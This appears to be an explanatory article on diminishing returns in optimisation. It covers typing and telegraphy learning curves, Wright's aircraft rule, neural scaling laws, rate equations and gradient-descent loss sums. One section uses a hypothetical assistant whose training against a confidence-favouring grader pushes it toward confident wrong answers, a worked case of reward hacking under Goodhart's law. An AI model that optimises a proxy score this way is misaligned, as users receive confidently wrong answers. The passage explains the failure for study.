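# Diminishing returns in optimisation: models of objectives that flatten under continued pressure

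## What flattens, and against what it is measured

Diminishing returns in optimisation means that each further unit of effort spent on improving a number improves it less than the unit before. This happens when a student practises typing, a factory builds aircraft or a company trains a neural network. Describing the pattern requires two quantities. The measured objective is the score that the process pushes up or the error that it pushes down. The optimisation pressure is the amount of work put into changing that objective, counted in a stated unit such as training steps, compute, samples drawn or pages typed. Often the objective seems to approach some finite value without ever passing it. That value is the ceiling, and the remaining distance to it is the gap.

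Typing makes a good everyday case because someone measured it carefully. Thurstone (1919), in *The Learning Curve Equation*, followed 51 students at a Pittsburgh business school. They took a four-minute typing test every week for seven months, and he counted the pages they had typed since the course began. Their average speed Y, in words per four minutes, fitted this formula, with X as the number of pages:

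$$Y = \frac{216\,(X + 19)}{X + 148}$$

The 216 is the ceiling. The 19 represents the students' prior general experience, expressed as pages of typing. The formula gives a beginner a speed of 28 words, rising to 104 after 100 pages, 136 after 200 and 154 after 300. So the first hundred pages add 76 words, the next hundred add 32 and the third hundred add 18.

A rate equation describes the same curve by its speed of improvement, as a function of the level already reached or of the pressure already applied. Differentiating Thurstone's formula gives one:

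$$\frac{dY}{dX} = \frac{(216 - Y)^2}{27{,}864}$$

At the start, the gap is 188 words and each page adds about 1.27 words to the test result. Halfway to the ceiling, the gap is 108 words and each page adds 0.42. The squared gap in the numerator is the decay term, the part of a rate equation that slows improvement. Other decay terms make the curve flatten more slowly or more quickly, and some produce curves with no ceiling.

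Thurstone tried about forty equations before choosing this one, and he excluded in advance any learning that did not show diminishing returns. The good fit is therefore not evidence that learning has to flatten. He also warned that the limit of 216 words depends on the curve continuing beyond the measurements as it had within them.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave a coding agent (a language model that edits and tests software in a loop) 55 real software problems from a public benchmark and let it revise its work for four rounds. The objective was how much of the test suite the code passed, and the pressure was the number of rounds. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. But the problems still open in the later rounds were also fewer and harder, so at least some of the slowdown may be due to the problems rather than the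 agent.

### From nonsense syllables to neural networks

The measurements begin with *Memory* (1885), in which the psychologist Ebbinghaus experimented on himself. He read lists of nonsense syllables a set number of times, relearned them a day later and recorded the time he saved. He wanted to know whether the savings would grow in equal steps, like the mercury in a thermometer as the temperature rises, or by less and less, like the turn of a magnetic needle as the current around it increases. From 8 readings up to 64, the savings grew evenly, by about 12.7 seconds per reading for a batch of six lists. He then tried shorter lists, with four times as many repetitions as memorising had required. At the earlier rate of saving, he should have needed no relearning the next day, but it still took about 35% of the original work. Ebbinghaus concluded that the savings per repetition had probably been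 declining all along, but by too little to distinguish from measurement error.

When Ebbinghaus spread the work over several days, the flattening was visible from the start. He learned the same nine 12-syllable lists again each day for six days, needing 158, 109, 75, 56, 37 and 31 repetitions. The day-to-day savings were 49, 34, 19, 19 and 6. He thought such savings shrank by a roughly constant factor, but acknowledged that he had few observations.

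Telegraph operators supplied the first well-known exception. Harter began studying them at Indiana University in 1893. *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (Bryan and Harter, 1897) describes his preliminary inquiry, which took eleven months and questioned 37 working operators. The sequel, *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (Bryan and Harter, 1899), treats the skill as a hierarchy of habits. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) credits the pair with discovering the plateau, a stretch in which the score barely changes while the learner reorganises the skill from letters to words and then to phrases.

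In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright proposed that every doubling of the total number of aircraft built cuts the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. This is a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's rule applied to the cumulative average labour per aircraft. Suppose the fraction is a fifth and the first aircraft takes 100 units of labour. The average over two aircraft is then 80, which makes 160 in total, so the second aircraft took 60. If the rule applied to individual aircraft instead, the second would take 80. Twenty years later, Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, was still examining whether the cost of individual units follows a straight line on logarithmic paper.

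Over the last decade, researchers have found power laws in the training of neural networks, which they call scaling laws. The error falls as a power of model size, amount of data and compute. According to Novikov, the exponents hold steady while these resources vary by five or six orders of magnitude. He cites an estimate of about 0.34 for the exponents on size and data. At that rate, each doubling of the data removes about 21% of the error that more data can remove, close to the one-fifth reduction in the aircraft example. Novikov also reports that some practitioners suspect that the published fits are cherry-picked.

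### The same data on different axes

Whether a curve flattens depends on what each axis measures, and the horizontal axis is easier to overlook. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test with one unit of compute and gains 5 points every time its developers double the compute. Its score is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It flattens sharply when plotted against compute itself, because the first 5 points take one extra unit, the next 5 take two, and the next gains take four, eight and sixteen. If the developers double their compute every six months, the score rises by a steady 10 points a year, so the same data can show both diminishing returns to compute and steady progress over time.

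Thurstone found a more surprising version of this in his typing data. Against pages typed, the students' average speed flattened from the first week. Against weeks of practice, it first accelerated and only later slowed. The explanation is simple enough. Faster typists get through more pages in a week, so if practice time stays constant, the pages per week grow in proportion to the speed Y, and the gain per week is proportional to

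$$Y\,(216 - Y)^2$$

This product is largest when Y is a third of the ceiling, or 72 words. Thurstone found the bend in the weekly curve at about 70. Students who start above a third of their ceiling would never show the early acceleration.

The choice of vertical axis can also change a curve's shape. Novikov points out that an exponential curve, whose gap to its limit shrinks by a constant factor per unit of practice, can become an S-curve if the examiner marks each action right or wrong against a critical error level. In an invented example, a task has 20 steps and the system passes only if it gets every step right. Its chance of error on each step is independent of the others and halves with every round of training.

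| Round | Error per step | Tasks passed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0% | |
| 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 6.9% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 27.5% | 20.6 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 53.0% | 25.5 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 73.0% | 20.0 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 12.5 |

The error halves each time, so in relative terms it neither takes off nor slows down late. The pass column shows no gain at first, then a surge that later fades. Some reports of abilities that "emerge" abruptly in large language models look like this, and Novikov cites work on one model in which much of the jump disappeared under a continuous metric. He calls S-curves that arise this way unnatural and recommends a better scale. That seems too strong, because the surge is a real gain for a customer who pays only for finished tasks. But it doesn't show a change in how the system learns.

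### Why a percentage has to flatten

The score that gains 5 points per doubling cannot keep its promise if it is a percentage. From 40 it reaches 100 after twelve doublings, and the rule has to break by then. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues turn this observation into a short theorem. Let quality run from 0 to 1, let it start at V₀, and let round t of revision add at least η_t on average, where every η_t is positive. Then

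$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0$$

An endless list of positive numbers with a finite sum must shrink towards zero. If every round raises a score that starts at 40%, the gains can total at most 60 points. However long the process runs, at most 12 rounds can add 5 points or more, at most 60 can add a full point or more, and at most 600 can add a tenth of a point or more.

The theorem is correct but rather weak. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the result as strict diminishing returns, which slightly overstates what the algebra proves. Three rounds that each gain one point can be followed by a round that gains thirty, as long as the gains eventually die away. The theorem also does not show where the score will level off, and a score that can go up to 100% may well settle at 55%. Nor does it show why the gains die away, since the same sum constrains a frozen model, a model that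 is still learning and a human being.

The same work includes data from 401 real development sessions with AI tools, in which the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit (a saved batch of changes) to the next. It fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before such tools existed, so the decline is not evidence of a limit peculiar to AI agents.

A saturated score also does not show that the ability behind it has stopped growing. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score at the launch in July 2025 at about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the launch set had 50 problems and the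 later one is a corrected set of 43. The score can now rise by at most 2.4 points, however capable the next model is.

Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI (September 2026), in a data insight on the trend of the index's frontier, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A steady rise in ability is quite enough to produce both pictures. Suppose that ability a goes up by one unit every two months, and that the share of problems solved is

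$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

As the ability a rises at a constant rate from −3 to 4 over fourteen months, the share of problems solved goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The share rises quickly at first, then flattens because few problems are left that the model might fail.

The index has limitations too. Epoch chose its units, and a rise that is steady in those units could speed up or slow down in others. The index can keep distinguishing the strongest models only while some of its benchmarks still do.

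### When the number is a stand-in

So far the measured objective has been roughly what somebody wanted. Often, though, it is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designer wants to improve but is hard or costly to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) examines how the link between the two breaks under optimisation, to the point where further effort becomes "ineffective or harmful".

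Diminishing returns and actual harm call for different models. In the simplest model of diminishing returns, the proxy equals the true objective plus random noise. Suppose the true quality of answers varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise is normally distributed with the same standard deviation. An answer that scores 30 points above average is then, on average, only 15 points above average in true quality. Selecting harder still helps, but on average half of any apparent gain is noise. A model of actual harm needs something more, such as a relationship that holds over the ordinary range and changes at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read low once the wind exceeds what the instruments can tolerate, so the link between measured wind and damage changes just where damage is worst.

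For language models, pressure on a proxy is often counted by how far the model's behaviour has moved. A policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities over its possible outputs, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the distance an optimised policy has travelled from the starting one:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here q_i is the starting probability of output i and p_i is its current probability. KL is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0, and a policy that now always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand times has a KL of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. KL measures how far the policy has moved rather than the effort spent moving it, so it is poorly suited to comparing different methods of optimisation.

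A hypothetical assistant gives three kinds of answer: vague, correct, and confident but wrong. An automatic grader, the proxy, scores them 0, 2 and 3 because it overrates confidence. Their true value to the user is 0, 2 and 0. Training shifts the mix towards answers that the grader scores higher.

| Vague / correct / confident but wrong | KL (nats) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 29% / 1% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
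| 23% / 70% / 7% | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.40 |
| 3% / 77% / 20% | 1.26 | 2.14 | 1.54 |
| 0% / 59% / 41% | 1.94 | 2.41 | 1.18 |
| 0% / 16% / 84% | 3.63 | 2.84 | 0.32 |

Early on, training mostly replaces vague answers with correct ones, and both columns rise. Once the vague answers are nearly gone, training can raise the grader's score further only by turning correct answers into confident wrong ones. The proxy column keeps rising, but by less per nat, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. By the last row, the user is worse off than before training started. Overoptimisation is the regime in which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls.

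### Ceiling, plateau or peak

Suppose a score has gone 40, 60, 70, 75. It might continue to 77.5, 78.8 and 79.4, approaching a ceiling of 80, which would be a reason to stop. It might stay at 76 for three readings and then rise to 84 and 91, which would be a reason to keep going. Or it might go to 76, 74 and 66, which would be a reason to go back to an earlier version. The first four readings are not enough to determine which will happen.

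Even a final ceiling depends on the set-up. Novikov models a learner who has some probability of mastering each situation when it comes up, and some probability of forgetting it. The learner's level settles where mastering and forgetting balance, at the mastering probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If these are 0.3 for mastering and 0.1 for forgetting, the ceiling is 75%. Halving the forgetting probability raises the ceiling to 86%, even though the mastering probability is unchanged.

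The telegraphers' plateau has a counterpart in neural networks called grokking, in which a network's error on unseen examples stays high for a long time and then drops abruptly to nearly zero. Novikov notes that the flat stretch can last a hundred to a thousand times as long as the phase before it, so waiting to see whether a plateau will end can take a lot of computation. Some plateaus are artefacts, since averaging learners who improve at different times can create a flat stretch that no single learner went through.

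An objective can peak and then decline even when no proxy is involved. In Novikov's model, the level of learning can fall only if the learner forgets or the mix of situations changes. Neither happens to the assistant in the table, and its decline is harder to detect because the proxy score never drops. Between the second and third rows, the true value rises slightly, from 1.40 to 1.54, just as it would near a ceiling, and the proxy is still rising when the true value starts to fall. Someone has to measure the true objective separately to detect the decline.

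## The main forms of decay and what each predicts

To extend a series such as 40, 60, 70, 75, a forecaster has to assume something about how the speed of improvement keeps falling. The simplest assumption is that the speed depends only on the gap. Write x for the gap and t for the pressure in steps, and let the speed be proportional to a power of the gap:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -c\,x^{1+a}$$

The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent a sets how sharply improvement slows as the gap closes. Thurstone's typing equation has a = 1, because the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of the gap. Chemists use the same general equation for the amount of a substance left in a reaction, and they call 1 + a the order of the reaction.

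### Solving for the gap

Put everything that involves x on one side and everything that involves t on the other:

$$x^{-(1+a)}\,dx = -c\,dt$$

If a = 0, the left side integrates to ln x. With a starting gap of x₀, this gives

$$x = x_0\,e^{-ct}$$

so the gap shrinks by the same fraction in every step. For any other a, the left side integrates to −x^(−a)/a. Setting x = x₀ at t = 0 and multiplying through by −a gives

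$$x^{-a} = x_0^{-a} + a\,c\,t \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \left(x_0^{-a} + a\,c\,t\right)^{-1/a}$$

When a is above 0, the bracket grows without limit. The gap shrinks but never reaches zero, and after many steps it is close to (act)^(−1/a), which is a power law. When a lies between −1 and 0, the term act is negative, so the bracket falls to zero after x₀^(−a)/(|a|c) steps and the gap closes completely. A tank draining through a hole in its base behaves this way, with a = −½, because the water level drops at a speed proportional to the square root of its height.

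Suppose the gap starts at 1 and initially closes at a rate of 0.1 per step. Then c is 0.1 whatever the exponent, since 1 to any power is 1. The remaining gap is:

| Steps | a = −½ | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.091 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.0099 | 0.071 |

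The gaps for a = 0 and a = 2 are still fairly close after five steps, but after 100 steps one is nearly 5,000 times the other.

The current rate of improvement is a poor guide to the remaining gap. After 30 steps, the systems with a = 0, 1 and 2 are improving by about 0.005 or 0.006 per step, but their remaining gaps are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.38.

The solution also gives the price of each further halving. Going from a gap of x to a gap of x/2 takes

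$$\frac{(2^a - 1)\,x^{-a}}{a\,c}$$

steps, or (ln 2)/c if a = 0. Each halving therefore costs 2^a times as many steps as the halving before it.

| Halving | a = −½ | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 15 |
| 2nd | 4.1 | 6.9 | 20 | 60 |
| 3rd | 2.9 | 6.9 | 40 | 240 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6.9 | 80 | 960 |
| 10th | 0.3 | 6.9 | 5,120 | 3,932,160 |

Closing 99% of the gap takes 46 steps if a = 0, 990 if a = 1 and 49,995 if a = 2. Returns diminish even faster under the scaling laws for neural networks. If the removable error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.34, a is about 2.9, and each halving of that error needs about 7.7 times as much data as the halving before.

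### How the chance of mastering sets the curve

Novikov gets several of these curves from a single learning equation. Leave out the forgetting in his model and suppose that a learner meets K equally common situations, one at a time. The level L is the share of situations it has mastered, so the gap is 1 − L. When an unfamiliar situation comes up, the learner masters it with probability g(L), and each situation is worth 1/K of the level. The average gain per encounter is then

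$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{K}\,g(L)\,(1-L)$$

and the choice of g determines the curve.

| Chance of mastering, g(L) | Average gain per encounter | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| γK (constant) | γ(1 − L) | Exponential |
| μKL (rises with the level) | μL(1 − L) | Logistic |
| ηK(1 − L)^a (falls as the level rises) | η(1 − L)^(1+a) | Power law |

The exponential and power-law rows approximately reproduce the worked example if there are ten situations and the learner is sure to master the first one it meets. They differ slightly because the differential equation treats steps as infinitely small. After ten encounters, the exponential learner's gap is 0.37 in the equation, but 0.35 if encounters are counted one at a time.

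The exponential learner masters every unfamiliar situation at once, but it slows down because more and more of the situations it meets are ones it already knows. At a level of 0.9, it learns nothing from nine encounters in ten. At that level, the learner with a = 1 also has only a one in ten chance of mastering an unfamiliar situation when it meets one, and with a = 2 the chance is one in a hundred.

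The table explains the exponential curve by something simpler, but it explains less about the power law, because the extra slowdown in that row is assumed, through g. Novikov criticises earlier models for likewise assuming the slowdown instead of deriving it. His main explanation of power laws instead keeps the learner's chance of mastery constant and makes some situations much rarer than others.

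The logistic row describes a learner for whom knowledge helps to acquire more knowledge. To solve it, separate the variables again:

$$\frac{dL}{L(1-L)} = \mu\,dt$$

The left side integrates to ln(L/(1 − L)), the logarithm of the odds, which therefore rises by μ in every step. This is the curve from the earlier benchmark example. From a starting level of L₀,

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-L_0}{L_0}\,e^{-\mu t}}$$

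A logistic learner that starts at 0% never improves, because its chance of mastering anything is zero. If it starts at 1% and μ is 0.1, it reaches only 2.7% after 10 steps and passes 50% at step 46. It gains 24 percentage points between steps 40 and 50, but less than 1 point between steps 90 and 100. By then the gap to 100% shrinks by almost the same fraction in each step, as in the exponential case.

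Novikov adds that an exponential improvement becomes logistic when the score is the reciprocal of the quantity that improves. Suppose a clerk needs 100 minutes per job at first and can never need fewer than 10, and the excess over 10 minutes halves every week. The clerk's weekly scores, in jobs per hour, are 0.6, 1.1, 1.8, 2.8, 3.8, 4.7 and 5.3. The gains grow until the fourth week and then shrink.

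### Growth without a ceiling

Improvement can also slow down for ever without approaching any limit. Let y be the level reached, and let the speed fall exponentially as the level rises:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,e^{-ky} \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{1}{k}\ln(1 + k\,r\,t)$$

Multiplying both sides by e^(ky) and integrating from a level of 0 gives the solution. If the initial speed r is 0.1 and k is 1, the level is 0.69 after 10 steps, 2.4 after 100 and 4.6 after 1,000. Eventually each doubling of the steps adds about 0.69.

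*EdgeBench* (2026), a study of long-running AI agents by ByteDance's Seed research group, derives this formula by assuming that each extra level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a fixed factor and that the agent searches at a constant pace. If successive levels take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, the agent completes the fourth level after 15 hours, the fifth after 31 and the sixth after 63.

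A gentler slowdown makes the speed fall as a power of the level:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y^{-b} \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \left(y_0^{\,1+b} + (1+b)\,r\,t\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

The level has to start above zero here, since the initial speed would otherwise be infinite. With b = 1, a starting level of 1 and a starting speed of 0.1, the level is 1.7 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 14.2 after 1,000. Eventually each doubling of the number of steps multiplies the level by 1.41. Ice on a still pond thickens roughly like this, because heat from the water has to escape through the existing ice.

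### Slowing with elapsed effort

All these equations tie the speed to the level. The speed may instead depend on how much effort has gone in already, and the resulting curve can look exactly the same. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) shows that skill approaches the difficulty of a task exponentially if the speed of learning depends only on the remaining gap, and as a power law if the speed also depends on elapsed time. Take the worked example with a = 1, where the gap after t steps is 10/(10 + t). The speed is

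$$0.1\,x^2 = \frac{x}{10 + t}$$

The left side depends only on the gap, while the right side describes a system that closes a smaller share of its gap the longer it has been running. Data from one undisturbed run can't show which description is correct, but a disturbance could. Suppose the gap is 0.1 after 90 steps, and then the task changes and the gap jumps back to 0.5. The speed would recover to 0.025 per step if it depends only on the gap, but would be only 0.005 per step if elapsed time slows the system.

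When the speed falls as a power of elapsed effort, a single exponent decides whether there is a limit. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used such a model for speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a computer game in the shortest time. Let R be the record time after t records. In their model,

$$\frac{d\ln R}{dt} = -A\,t^{\beta}$$

If β is below −1, the total of all future improvements in ln R is finite and the record approaches a positive floor. Otherwise, the total is infinite and the record falls towards zero. Across the first 50 records in 25 categories of game, the average β was −0.93, with a spread of about 0.09 between categories. That range includes −1, so it is unclear whether the typical game has a positive floor. The slowdown did not clearly show where the records would have to stop, even though a record time of zero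 is impossible.

They estimated a β of about −0.5 on a log-odds scale for machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. They saw no floor in those data either, although they suspected that most of the benchmarks have an error rate no model can get below.

### Reading the decay term off data

A graph of score against time flattens under every form of decay, so plotting the speed of improvement against the score is more informative. If a = 0, the points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling. If a is above 0, they lie on a curve that flattens as it nears zero. A logistic process gives an arch that peaks at half the ceiling. Logarithmic growth gives a curve that never reaches zero and becomes a straight line when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the speed.

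For the family with a ceiling, the speed is proportional to the gap raised to the power 1 + a, so its (1 + a)th root is proportional to the gap and plots as a straight line. An analyst can try the speed itself for a = 0, its square root for a = 1 and its cube root for a = 2, then see which gives the straightest line and where that line meets zero.

*EdgeBench* supplies suitable numbers. It gave five models 134 long tasks and recorded the average of their best scores so far, on a scale of 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 39.0 after two hours, then 45.7, 48.1, 49.8, 50.9 and 51.3 at two-hour intervals. Its gains were therefore 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. Plot each gain against the middle of the interval in which it happened, and draw the best straight line by least squares:

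| Vertical axis | Form | Ceiling where the line meets zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | a = 0 | 51.5 |
| Square root of gain | a = 1 | 54.8 |
| Cube root of gain | a = 2 | 58.3 |
| Logarithm of gain | Logarithmic growth | None |

The line for a = 0 gives 3.2 for the second gain, well above the actual 2.4, and the logarithmic form also fits rather badly. The fits for a = 1 and a = 2 are about equally good, but one implies that the agent has 3.5 points left to gain and the other implies 7.

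The score at which progress is fastest, with time on a logarithmic scale, cannot show which S-curve applies unless the ceiling is known. *EdgeBench* compares several S-curves by where this point falls as a percentage of the ceiling. It falls at 50% for the logistic curve, 37% for the Gompertz curve, which also describes the growth of tumours, and 63% for the Weibull curve. Nobody has observed the ceiling, so if progress is fastest at a score of 25, the ceiling could be 50, 68 or 40, depending on the curve. The fits hardly separate the candidates either. Four S-curves had typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.717 for a straight line in the logarithm of time. *EdgeBench* favours the logistic curve because of a theory about how agents learn, but states that the data do not rule out the others.

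Those scores are averages over many tasks and repeated runs. Most measurements are noisier, and noise affects a speed much more than it affects a level. *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (2025) explains that estimating a speed involves dividing the difference between readings by a small step, which greatly amplifies their errors. In the worked example, suppose each reading of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two successive readings then has an error of about 0.014. That is tolerable at the start, when the true speed is 0.1, but after 30 steps the true speed is about 0.005 and the error is nearly three times as large. Comparing readings ten steps apart reduces the error to 0.0014 per step. But over those ten steps the gap of the a = 0 system falls from 0.050 to 0.018, so it is unclear which level the speed belongs to.

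Noise can also create a slowdown that never happened. If a reading is too high by luck, the level looks higher than it is, and the gain from there to the next reading looks smaller. Suppose the true scores of a set of systems have a standard deviation of 10 points, every system then improves by exactly 4 points, and each reading has an independent error of 5 points. A plot of measured gain against measured starting score will slope downwards by

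$$\frac{5^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.2$$

points of gain per point of score. An analyst would conclude that the systems close a fifth of their gap per interval and have a ceiling 20 points above their average score. In fact nothing has slowed down.

Evolutionary biologists use this plot to test whether beneficial mutations help an organism less when it is already fit. Berger and Postma's *Biased Estimates of Diminishing-Returns Epistasis?* (2014) showed that regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, produces a similar pattern. The bias was often small, but few studies had corrected for it.

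One remedy is to test every system twice at the start, using one result as the starting level and the other to calculate the gain, so that the errors in level and gain are independent. A milder bias in the opposite direction remains, because noise in the starting level makes the estimated slope shallower than the real one.

If measurement errors are small and their size is known, an analyst can check how much they matter by adding more. *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* used this check on the correlation between the fitness of founding strains and their later gains. Measurement error accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the founders' fitness, and adding the same amount of error again changed the correlation only from 0.522 to 0.518 in one environment and from 0.417 to 0.415 in the other.

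*Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* describes a method for cases where the size of the error is unknown. It examines whether young shellfish die faster where they are crowded, an effect that counting errors exaggerate. An analyst can assume that crowding makes no difference and calculate how large the counting errors would have to be to produce the observed result. For a slope of −0.2 in the example of the improving systems, errors would have to make up 20% of the variance in the starting scores. If repeated tests of the same system vary much less than that, at least part of the slowdown is real.

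### What depends on the form

To see how much the choice of form matters, give several curves the same initial speed, 0.1 per step, and make them begin to slow equally sharply. This requires different ceilings: 1 for a = 0, 2 for a = 1 and 3 for a = 2. In general the ceiling has to be 1 + a. As a increases without limit, the curve turns into logarithmic growth, which has no ceiling. The levels reached are:

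| Steps | a = 0, ceiling 1 | a = 1, ceiling 2 | a = 2, ceiling 3 | Logarithmic, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.64 | 4.62 |

Three of the curves eventually level off at 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth grows without limit. Yet the highest and lowest levels differ by only 3% after five steps and about 10% after ten, by which time every curve has lost at least half its initial speed.

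The time needed to reach a distant target is just as uncertain. Reaching a level of 1.5 takes 35 steps under logarithmic growth, 45 with a = 2 and 60 with a = 1, and with a = 0 the system never reaches it. The gain from doubling the number of steps depends on when the doubling happens. Going from 5 steps to 10 adds between 0.24 and 0.29 under every form. Going from 100 to 200 adds 0.65 under logarithmic growth, 0.29 with a = 2, 0.15 with a = 1 and almost nothing with a = 0.

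Short-range forecasts hardly depend on the form of decay. Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 machine-learning benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.8% for a model in which improvements shrink exponentially and 10.6% for one in which they shrink as a power law, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement at all. They concluded that their data could not settle which kind of shrinkage was right.

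A successful short-range forecast is weak evidence that the fitted curve has the right form. *EdgeBench* fits an S-curve to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average score and predicts the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. But Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 2.0. With so little change to predict, a curve with the wrong ceiling could have done nearly as well.

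## Why gradient training slows down

Several rate equations often fit one run about equally well, so it helps to know how the system works inside. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, and the measured objective is an error called the loss. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, would affect the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

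Near its lowest point, the loss usually has the shape of a bowl. The simplest bowl has one direction:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,w^2$$

Here w is the distance from the best value and λ is the curvature, which is large for a steep bowl and small for a shallow one. The slope is λw, so a step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. After t steps,

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,w_0 \approx w_0\,e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

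With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum and 19% of the remaining loss, so both decay exponentially.

A real network has many directions, and they share one learning rate. If the learning rate η is above 2/λ in a direction with curvature λ, each step lands farther from the bottom than it started, so the steepest direction limits how fast training can go in all the others. Suppose the steepest direction has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of 0.0001. Even with a learning rate of 1, it takes about 6,900 steps to halve the distance to the bottom in the shallow direction.

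### Adding up the directions

Number the directions from the steepest to the shallowest. Let direction k have curvature k^(−b) and let its initial error, the distance it has to travel, be k^(−a). (These letters are unrelated to the exponents in the earlier rate equations.) Write τ for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The total loss is

$$L(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k k^{-(2a+b)}\,e^{-2k^{-b}\tau}$$

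Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, find the long-run behaviour of this kind of sum with a short argument. Direction k takes a time of about k^b to learn. By time τ, training has therefore dealt with the directions up to about K = τ^(1/b) and has hardly touched the rest. The untouched directions contribute a total proportional to K^(−(2a+b−1)), and substituting for K gives

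$$L(\tau) \propto \tau^{-(2a+b-1)/b}$$

This requires 2a + b to be above 1, since the initial loss would otherwise be infinite.

When a = 0.5 and b = 2, the exponent is (1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1, so the loss is proportional to 1/τ. An integral matches the sum almost exactly once τ reaches about 10, and it gives L = 1/(8τ).

| Training time τ | Directions mostly learned | Loss in direction 1 | Total loss |
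|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.601 |
| 1 | about 1 | 0.068 | 0.139 |
| 10 | about 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | about 10 | 0 | 0.00125 |
| 10,000 | about 100 | 0 | 0.0000125 |

The loss in each direction decays exponentially, but the total loss falls at a rate approximately proportional to the square of the loss remaining. At τ = 100, about 84% of the remaining loss lies beyond the tenth direction. Ten times as much training reaches only about 3.2 times as many directions.

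The power law also lasts only while there are still shallower directions left to learn. In a network with only 100 directions, the loss would follow the power law until τ was around 10,000, then fall exponentially again at the very slow rate of the last few directions.

So far the curvatures and initial errors are assumptions. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, derived them for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the network has to learn whether a point in d dimensions lies inside some region, the loss falls with an exponent of 1/(d + 1). Halving the loss therefore takes 8 times as much training in two dimensions, where the exponent is 1/3, and 32 times as much in four, where it is 1/5. A smoother target, produced by another random network, gives an exponent of 3/(d + 1). Their main derivation applies when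 the weights move so little that the curvatures stay fixed, but networks in practice often change their internal features as they learn.

### Common and rare situations

A very similar sum appears when Novikov's learner, which here masters every new situation at once and never forgets it, meets some situations more often than others. Let situation k come up with probability p_k. The chance that it has not come up in D encounters is (1 − p_k)^D, so the chance that the next encounter brings something unfamiliar is

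$$x(D) = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

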